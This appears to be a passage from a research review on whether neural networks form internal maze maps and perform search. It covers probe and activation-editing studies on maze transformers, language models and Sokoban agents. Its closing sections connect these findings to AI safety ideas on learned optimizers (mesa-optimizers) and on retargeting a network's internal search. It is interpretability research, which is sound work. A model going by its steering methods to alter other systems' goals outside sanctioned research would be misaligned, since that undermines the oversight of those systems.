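The researchers then checked that the heads create these features. For each connection, they replaced a head's output at the semicolon with its average over mazes without that connection. This weakened the connection's feature. In Stan, the features that weakened most were for connections in the parts of the maze that the head normally handles.

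### Adding and removing connections

Spies and colleagues edited the network's representation of a maze without changing the input text. To remove a wall between two squares, they set the feature for a connection between those squares to the highest value they had seen in a sample of mazes. If the edit works, the network writes a path straight through the wall instead of, say, a nine-step route around it. To remove a connection, they set its feature to zero.

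The researchers tested the edit on 200 examples for each connection and counted only those that the network had solved beforehand. Adding connections generally worked better than removing them. They suggest that the networks rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent.

A simpler reason may be that the two edits aren't equally strong. A false connection has no semicolon of its own, so the researchers turned its feature on at every semicolon in the list. A 5×5 maze without loops has 24 connections, so this adds the false one in 24 places. A real connection's feature is nearly always zero except at its own semicolon, so removing it changes only one place. After a removal, the original text still names the two squares, and later layers could get the connection from there. The mouse's network was similarly easier to redirect by raising an activation in channel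 55 than by erasing the channel.

Adding a connection worked in 35% of cases in Stan, and removing one never worked. The removal result is weak evidence about Stan's map, because Stan couldn't solve the test mazes even before the edit. Each maze had one extra connection for the researchers to remove, which made the list of connections longer than any in Stan's training. Stan had not learned to handle text positions that far along. Terry's relative encoding handles longer lists better.

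The 35% matters because Stan fails when an extra connection is written into the text, but sometimes finds the new route when the same connection is added by turning on its feature. The layers that compute the path can therefore handle more connections than Stan can read from the text.

### What the edits leave open about route-finding

A world model is an internal representation that preserves the structure of the environment and affects what the network does. The connection features meet both conditions, and Spies and colleagues' edits are much better evidence for the second than the probes were. But this world model takes little work to build, because the maze text already lists every connection and the features encode that list in a form that later layers can use. A network that plays Othello, by contrast, has to work out the board from a sequence of moves.

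A successful edit shows that those layers respond to a changed map, but not how they compute the path. Both a search and a good heuristic would respond to the change. Even a rule that just heads for the target would use a new opening when it reached one, though Stan and Terry must have learned more than that, because such a rule would fail in far more than 5% of mazes. Breaking down the edit results by distance to the new opening would be more informative. If an opening ten steps away changes the first move, the network must be using information about distant parts of the maze.

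Work on transformers trained on similar tasks suggests several ways to turn a map into a path. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) studied a network that finds paths in branching trees with 99.7% accuracy. The network starts at the goal and works backward one connection per layer. For longer paths, it also works backward from other points and joins the pieces. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) found something similar in a transformer that learns the position of a reward from its earlier experience. The tokens on the route to the reward seem to acquire a tag, starting with those nearest the reward.

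A faster method is to merge sets of reachable squares. If each token records the squares within one step, the next layer can combine these records to cover two steps, and the layer after that four. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) found evidence of this in small transformers. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) shows mathematically that each layer beyond the second can double how far ahead a transformer checks before it moves. Stan and Terry have five layers left after they record the connections. Working backward one step per layer would cover 5 steps, while doubling could cover 32, which is more than the 24 steps in the longest possible route through a 5×5 maze.

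Some transformers find good paths without appearing to search. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to predict shortest paths in networks of up to 10 points. The transformers learned to place connections in an abstract space that reflects the network's overall shape. The researchers found that an algorithm can find approximately shortest paths in such a space by greedily choosing one point after another, without comparing complete routes. If Terry did something like this, adding a connection would change the space and therefore the path, so the edit would succeed even though Terry was using a goal-conditioned heuristic.

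### Maps that a network has to infer

Whether a transformer forms a map seems to depend on what it learns to predict. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter OpenAI design, on walks through 4×4 grids. Every square had a random two-letter name, so a walk might begin "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". If the walk then goes west and north, it returns to "ab", which a network can predict only if it keeps track of where the walk has been.

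One network, the forager, learned to predict the next step of random walks. Another, the planner, received a walk that visited all 16 squares once and learned to write the shortest path between two of them. The researchers then trained a copy of the planner further on random walks of 10 to 50 steps instead of these complete tours.

To find out when each network stops needing the original directions, the researchers set the numbers for all the past direction words to zero at the input to one layer at a time. When they did this in the forager's early layers, it completed almost no loops of 4 to 12 steps. From layer 8 of 12 onward, it completed them perfectly, apparently because it had already combined the directions into a record of where each square is. Probes also read the squares' coordinates most accurately from about layer 8.

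The planners showed no such change, and their performance recovered only gradually as the researchers moved the edit to later layers. This suggests that the planners kept working from the directions instead of a finished map. The original planner was perfect at its own task but failed completely when the walk had a different length. On 5×5 grids, it found 3.6% of the straight paths between opposite edges. The retrained planner scored over 97% with random walks of 10 to 50 steps and averaged 42.2% on 5×5 grids, but it depended on the direction words in the same way.

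Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that training on exploration encourages models to form maps, while training on shortest paths encourages narrower tricks. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exploration, because the models were also scored differently. The forager had to predict every step of its walk, which rewards keeping track of position. The planners were scored only on their predictions of the path, and this was true even of the retrained planner, which also saw random walks.

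The result also seems to conflict with an earlier finding about maze transformers. In a poster, *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy and colleagues reported that training on solving mazes produced a world model, but training on following corridors didn't. The two kinds of map are different, though. The maze transformers record which squares connect, which a solver needs to know at every fork. The forager records coordinates on a grid without walls, where a planner can find a shortest path by counting steps in each direction. Neither the forager nor the planners faced dead ends.

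### Large language models on grid mazes

General-purpose language models do much better on mazes when they can write out their reasoning. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 50 mazes at each size from 5×5 to 9×9. Each maze came either as a list of connections or as a grid of characters showing walls and open squares. The table shows the results for 5×5 mazes without worked examples.

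| Model | List, direct answer | List, step-by-step reasoning | Grid, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 86% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 78% | 26% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 14% | 74% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini | 32% | 30% | 32% |

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a robust map should do about equally well with both formats, and that the gap shows the model relies on tricks specific to one of them. This is suggestive, but the gap might also arise if a model parses one format badly and forms a faulty map that it then uses well. Li and colleagues also scored a path as correct only if it matched the reference path exactly. Their mazes contain loops, so some equally short paths may have counted as errors.

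Much of the difficulty with pictures comes from misreading the maze. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave models images of 100 mazes. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31 from the images and 90 when it received each maze as a correct text grid. GPT-5.5 solved 96 from the images at medium reasoning effort, but 15 with reasoning turned off.

Models whose reasoning was visible, such as the Claude models, searched for a route. They copied the image into a grid of text, traced a route, backtracked when they hit a wall and compared the lengths of different routes. They kept doing this even when Rodríguez Salgado told them not to. The GPT models' reasoning was not visible, so the evidence that they work the same way is indirect, such as the benefit they get from more reasoning. GPT-5.5 solved four of ten 20×20 mazes, but it reached its output limit in two of the failures, so the result reflects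 that limit as much as its ability to search.

A model that writes out its search can change its plan when it reaches a dead end, and anyone can read the alternatives. The maze transformers have no scratchpad, so any search they do must happen inside the network. Success at written search is therefore weak evidence about what happens within a single pass through the layers.

In *Lost in Aggregation*, Jiang, Luo and Meng (2026) studied where three older models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, go wrong when navigating mazes. Across 1,050 mazes, all three models' success rates fell to nearly zero by a maze size of 10×10, even with step-by-step reasoning. The first mistake was a wrong turn at a junction in 59% of failures, a misreading of nearby walls in 39%, and a wrong general direction in only 1%. These failures resemble those of the small maze transformer, which nearly always reached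 the target but often ignored the walls.

The researchers argue that the models have the separate skills but can't combine them over a long route. They cite the models' scores of 30–75% on single questions about mazes much larger than they could solve. But guessing would score 25% on most of these questions and 50% on one type, so at the lower end the models barely had the skills to combine. Dividing up the work helped more, with GPT-4o's success rate rising by up to 92 percentage points in mid-sized mazes when a simple program walked the corridors and asked it only which way to turn at junctions.

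Mazes that a model has to explore are harder. In *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026), four models received only a text observation after each move, and none of them beat a random walk in mazes of 5×4 or larger. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) reports that two newer frontier models solved 18 of 100 interactive mazes, while three earlier ones solved 6 of 150. Neither newer model solved any maze that contained a switch, because they did not discover what the switch did.

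### Does a language model act on its internal map?

All these tests use only a model's written output. Arghal and colleagues also examined the activations of GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through text grids of 7×7 to 15×15 squares. They trained probes to predict what was in each square from the activations just before the model began to reason. A linear probe was right for only 39.1% of squares on 11×11 grids, while a small neural network was right for 75.7%. The activations therefore contain the information, but not in the simple form that Ivanitskiy and colleagues found.

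The decoded maps were blurry. They placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, even on the largest grids, but they often missed walls. The missing walls are only weak evidence that the model represents the direction of the goal without the layout of the maze, because the probes used only a few tokens at the end of the prompt, and the model can still look up walls in the text of the grid when needed.

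Arghal and colleagues then asked whether the model's mistakes made sense given its map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% on average would have been right on the decoded one. They take this as a sign that many failures come from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The figure reached 88.4% on grids with few walls, where several moves are often equally good, so a match can easily happen by chance. It fell to 37.4% in mazes without loops, where only one move is right.

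The model's activations also contained some information about its plans. A probe predicted the model's next move correctly 66.5% of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5% before. The best probe for the first five moves, which used activations from before the reasoning, got all five right in only 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The accuracy of the decoded maps fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it. The model may rely less on a map of the whole grid in those activations once it has worked out a move in writing.

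The model was sometimes drawn to an object it had no use for. In one set of grids, the researchers removed the door but left its key. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17%, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys are worth collecting. If so, the goal stated in the prompt competes with attractions learned in training, much as the cheese competes with the top-right corner in the mouse's network.

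Unlike Spies and colleagues, Arghal and colleagues didn't use their decoded maps to redirect the model. Copying in activations from another grid changed the model's moves only when done at every layer at once, so it's unclear whether the model relies on the particular map that the probes can read.

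## What does search inside a network look like when it is found?

Two ideas about AI safety, Hubinger and colleagues' learned optimizers and Wentworth's proposal to retarget a network's search, depend on whether trained networks contain search, meaning that they choose among possible plans by an objective represented inside them. Hubinger and colleagues' definition doesn't require the objective to be in one place or easy to change. Wentworth's proposal also assumes that the target is a separate input to the search, so that someone can replace it while everything else keeps working.

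A network could meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition and still be useless for Wentworth's proposal. For example, a program might search by comparing delivery routes to a depot, but have the depot's location built into all its rules for scoring roads. It would then have no separate address that someone could replace to change the destination.

Neither idea specifies what search would look like in a network's activations, but together they suggest some tests:

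- The network represents possible plans before the agent acts on them.
- It revises those plans when they would have bad consequences.
- Changing a plan inside the network changes what the agent does.
- More computing time produces better plans.
- The agent is about equally skilled whichever target someone sets.

An agent that uses only heuristics could pass some of these tests. An agent with fixed habits is predictable, so a probe might read its future moves from the activations even if the network had no plan. Extra time might help only because information needs several steps to cross the network's internal grid. An agent that passes all of the first four tests is harder to explain without search. The fifth test matters mainly for retargeting, since an agent can search well for one kind of target and badly for every other.

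### A box-pushing agent

The best-studied positive case is an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, and the level becomes unsolvable if that corner isn't a target. A player who doesn't look ahead will often ruin a level within a few moves.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent with three main layers, each with 32 channels of 8×8 activations, one position for each square of the board. Before each move the network runs through the three layers three times and carries the resulting activations over to the next move, whereas the mouse's network makes a single pass and carries nothing over. The researchers trained the agent by trial and error for 250 million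 moves, without giving it a model of the game's rules or a search procedure. It solved 97.3% of new levels of the kind it had trained on.

They guessed that if the agent planned, it would do so square by square, so they looked for two pieces of information about each square. One is whether the agent will later step onto the square and, if so, from which direction. The other is whether a box will be pushed off the square and, if so, which way. If the agent is going to push a box two squares to the right and then one square up onto a target, the box labels should trace that route. The box's current square and the next one should be labeled "right", the square below the target "up", and the target itself "never".

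Linear probes could read these arrows from the 32 activations at a single square's position. The researchers scored the probes from 0 to 1, where 1 means a probe finds every case without false alarms. In the second layer, the scores for the four directions of box movement were between 0.91 and 0.93. Probes that used the square's contents in the input instead scored 0.31 for one direction and 0 for the others. Those low scores are unsurprising, because the contents of one square reveal little about where boxes will go. But when both kinds of probe also covered the eight surrounding squares, the probes on activations scored about 0.93 and the probes on the input scored about 0.41.

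The researchers also tested whether the network stores its plan as an ordered list of moves. Probes of an entire layer predicted the agent's action one to ten moves ahead only slightly better than probes of the input did. The network seems to represent where things will move, but not exactly when.

### How the plan changes before the agent moves

Decoding the arrows after each pass through the layers shows the plan taking shape. Some trails grow from a box towards a target, while others grow backward from a target until they meet a box. Several trails can grow at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, a standard method that searches from both ends of a problem until the two searches meet.

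The trails also change in ways that suggest the network is evaluating routes. In one level, the arrows at first lead a box down a short corridor to a target, but pushing it that way would block the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Over the next few passes, a longer route replaces those arrows. In another level, two boxes have trails to the same target until one trail switches to a different target.

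The researchers also changed the board during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the arrows changed to show a detour. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan only sometimes switched to the shorter route. They suspect that the network treats some routes as complete and stops searching for better ones.

The researchers selected these examples from levels they designed by hand, mostly five for each kind of behavior, so the examples don't show how often the network revises its plans this way. They also don't show how much the network predicts, because a simple rule that weakens one of two trails ending at the same target would produce the second example. That rule responds to a consequence of the plan, but only to one that comes up constantly in Sokoban.

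### Does more time help?

Bush and colleagues gave the network more time by making the agent stand still for its first five moves, which added 15 passes through the layers. The arrows matched the agent's later behavior more closely as the passes went on.

A set of corridor levels shows what the agent uses its waiting time for. A box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target seals the corridor, so the agent has to push that box out of the way first. When the corridors were two squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting. To solve at least half, it needed two moves of waiting when the corridors were 10 squares long and three when they were 14 squares long.

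The decoded plans are better evidence of search than the delay alone, because any network that passes information between neighboring squares would take longer over longer distances, whether or not it searches. At first, the plans send the agent straight toward the first box. During the wait, a path grows backward from the far end of the corridor, and once it reaches the entrance, the plan for the first box changes.

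The benefit from extra time appeared during training along with the arrows. Bush and colleagues tested versions of the network saved over the first 50 million moves of training. The versions from which probes could read the arrows well also solved more levels after waiting.

### Editing the plan

The researchers changed the agent's plan by adding a probe's learned weights for an answer, such as "never" or "right", to the activations at a chosen square. They first did this in 200 levels where the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and normally took the short one. They added the "never" weights at the squares of the short path and the weights for a direction at the start of the long path. In another 200 levels, they did the same for the route of a box. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level the long way.

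| Route edited | Vectors added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | From trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | From trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of about the same size worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely from one vector to another. Disturbing every square of the short path may sometimes be enough to keep the agent off it. The trained vectors still did much better, most clearly for box routes in the third layer. In the examples shown, the researchers marked only the first square of the long route, and the network filled in the rest.

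These edits made the agent's play worse, which is easier than making it better, so the researchers also edited plans in 200 corridor levels that the agent could not solve without waiting. In one version, they added a single arrow that represented the agent stepping into the corridor. When they added it in the second layer, the agent usually pushed the first box aside and solved the level.

This is the best evidence that the network uses one part of a plan to work out another. The arrow didn't indicate how to push the box, so to choose the right push, the network had to combine the agent's planned step with the knowledge that a box at the entrance would be in the way. A learned rule against pushing boxes onto squares the agent needs later could explain this, but that rule would have to operate on a representation of the future, which is a large part of what people mean by planning.

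### How the network extends and erases routes

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues traced the mechanism through the weights of another agent with the same design. They could read the plan without probes because 59 of the 96 channels in the three layers carry parts of the agent's or the boxes' future paths. For example, one channel is active at squares from which a box will move down.

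The researchers tested this division by erasing what a set of channels had stored from the previous move, while letting the network recompute those channels from the current image. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

The network builds a route in several steps:

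- Filters that respond to boxes and targets place the first arrows beside them.
- Other filters copy each arrow onto the next square, forward from boxes and backward from targets.
- Weaker filters continue a route around a corner, so a route normally runs straight until something stops it.
- Walls produce negative values, which the copying filters carry back along the route, erasing it.
- Where two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

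The negative values allow the network to backtrack. In one 20×20 level, a route grew backward from the target, continued straight at a fork and hit a wall. Negative values then spread back to the fork, the first branch faded, and the other branch grew until it connected with the box's route. When the researchers made the negative values near the wall positive, the network's route went through the wall.

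The researchers repeated this test on 512 levels, at points where part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative value. Making the value positive prevented the fading in 85% of cases in the channels that store moves more than about ten steps ahead, but in only 49% in the channels for nearer moves. They attribute the lower rate to the nearer-move channels also using negative values for other purposes. They also found path channels, copying filters and competition between directions in four more networks trained from other random seeds, so the mechanism isn't specific to one training run.

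Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their agent is a mesa-optimizer, the kind of learned optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues described. The evidence for the search half of the definition is strong, since the network represents competing routes at once, extends them, drops those that fail and acts on the winner.

The objective is harder to find. The researchers identify it with the strength of the activations in the path channels, because the network chooses stronger routes over weaker ones. But these activations are also the plan itself, and their strength doesn't measure what training rewarded. Each move slightly reduces the reward, yet a route's strength doesn't reflect its length. The network usually chooses short routes because they are the first to connect a box with a target.

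An experiment distinguished between the two explanations. The researchers started the network with two half-finished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long in total and the other 7. When both needed two more squares to reach the target, the network chose the longer route. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network's objective could be described as finishing a route as soon as possible, but no part of the network seems to store that objective separately from the process that carries it out.

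The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, switches to another and then returns to the first, and the researchers can't say what triggers the switch. They also can't explain why moving the agent's starting position by one square can change which plan it follows, even when the new plan is no better.

### Can the Sokoban search have another target?

Within Sokoban, the search is quite flexible. Bush and colleagues' network formed plans in levels with five or six boxes and targets, although it had trained on levels with four. It also planned routes on boards without an agent, though it later erased the routes on some of these boards.

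Taufeeque and colleagues' network also worked on some boards larger than the 10×10 ones in its training. It solved a zigzag level at sizes up to 15×15 and the backtracking level at 20×20, but failed on larger versions of each. The activations faded as routes grew longer. If each copy kept 80% of an arrow's strength, for instance, an arrow ten squares farther on would have about 11% of the original strength. Multiplying the weights of the copying filters and related connections by 1.2 let the network solve the zigzag level at sizes up to 25×25 and the backtracking level at sizes up to 40×40. Larger multipliers could trap the plan in a loop.

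It is striking that the researchers used knowledge of the network's internals to improve its search without retraining it. But they extended the search's reach and did not change its target. The edits in both Sokoban studies change routes or actions. A closer equivalent of the mouse experiments would be to write a false target into the channels that mark targets and see whether the network builds a route backward from it. The mechanism's design suggests that this could work, although the image would keep supplying the positions of the real targets.

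Even if it did work, the new target would have to be another square for a box. The network has no obvious place for a goal such as "keep the boxes away from the walls" or "visit every square". Its starting points are boxes, its end points are targets, and its filters encode how boxes move. Bush and colleagues describe the algorithm as domain-specific and note that Sokoban suits bidirectional search unusually well because it is obvious where to start at each end.

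The same design can learn something similar in another game when trained from scratch. Bush and colleagues trained a new agent on a small version of Pac-Man, in which the player eats food in a maze while ghosts give chase. They found little evidence of the agent's whole future path in its activations, but they could use probes to decode which squares it would visit in the next 16 moves. The decoded paths often led to a power pill or a ghost that the agent could eat. They call these results very preliminary, and they didn't edit this agent's plans.

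The Sokoban agent does well on the first four tests and only partly passes the fifth. It can handle new arrangements of its usual targets, which a memorized set of moves would not allow, but Wentworth's proposal requires far more.

### Planning without repeated passes

Repeated passes make the Sokoban agent's planning easy to observe, but a network may be able to plan without them. Bush and colleagues also trained a Sokoban agent with no memory, whose 24 residual blocks each run once per move. Probes for box movements became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's movements improved up to about the sixteenth. In two of the four levels shown, a complete plan had formed by the tenth block. Edits at the first block could redirect the agent as before.

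A network of fixed depth can therefore do something like this search across its layers, so making a single pass doesn't rule out search in the mouse's network. But search would be harder for the mouse's network, which has only 15 convolutions for much larger mazes. The Sokoban network has 48 for an 8×8 board and never shrinks its grid.

### A model that revises whole maze paths

A network can also improve its answer by repeating a computation, without visibly comparing plans. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) studied a transformer with 27 million parameters that receives a 30×30 maze with a marked start and goal and outputs the same maze with a path drawn in. The transformer learned from solved mazes instead of by trial and error.

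The model keeps two sets of activations, a fast state and a slow state, and works in up to 16 rounds. In each round it updates the fast state four times and the slow state twice, then produces a complete answer from the slow state. Researchers can therefore see how the path changes from round to round.

Almost all the improvement came early. The share of answers that were valid paths from start to goal rose from 24.7% after the first round to 88.7% after the second, then levelled off near 93%. Preventing either state from changing after the first few rounds made hardly any difference. The same kind of model kept improving over many rounds on Sudoku puzzles.

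The maze model refines its paths mostly in one large correction, but this doesn't rule out a longer search. Each update passes through four transformer layers, so a single round contains 24 layers of computation. The model could extend or reject routes within a round without those steps appearing in its answers.

To find out where the path is stored, Rodrigues and Kang replaced one of the states with the corresponding state from a different maze. Replacing the fast state lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fifth round onward. Replacing the slow state did little until the last round, when it lowered the share by 26 points. They conclude that the fast state carries the path while the model is working on it, and that the slow state matters most when the model produces its answer.

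But setting the fast state to zero in any single round never lowered the share by more than 4.5 points. The model apparently recovers from missing information much better than from wrong information. The results don't show that the wrong information was a route. A state from another maze may also carry that maze's walls, and a model that mixed up two sets of walls would draw invalid paths even if it had no stored plan. The evidence for a stored plan would be stronger if the model had started to draw the other maze's path.

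Probes could decode a lot from both states, including whether a square is on the best path. Some of the scores are less impressive than they look. By the last round, a probe on the slow state could predict whether the model's answer was a valid path with 95.7% accuracy, but about 93% of the answers were valid, so always guessing "valid" would have been almost as accurate.

Rodrigues and Kang then removed the probes' learned directions from the activations. This hardly affected the model's answers, and removing random directions had a similar effect. In the Sokoban results, adding vectors from probes did change the agent's route. Both results can hold because removing information is a different test from adding it. If a network stores the same fact in several ways, erasing one copy may do nothing, while adding a strong false signal can still disrupt the later layers.

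A sparse autoencoder didn't isolate the important information either. Removing its 50 most active features lowered the share of valid paths by 3.0 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4. Rodrigues and Kang take this as a sign that the computation is spread across the model's activations. Marking a different goal square in the maze still redirects the model, but they found no small set of features to edit instead.
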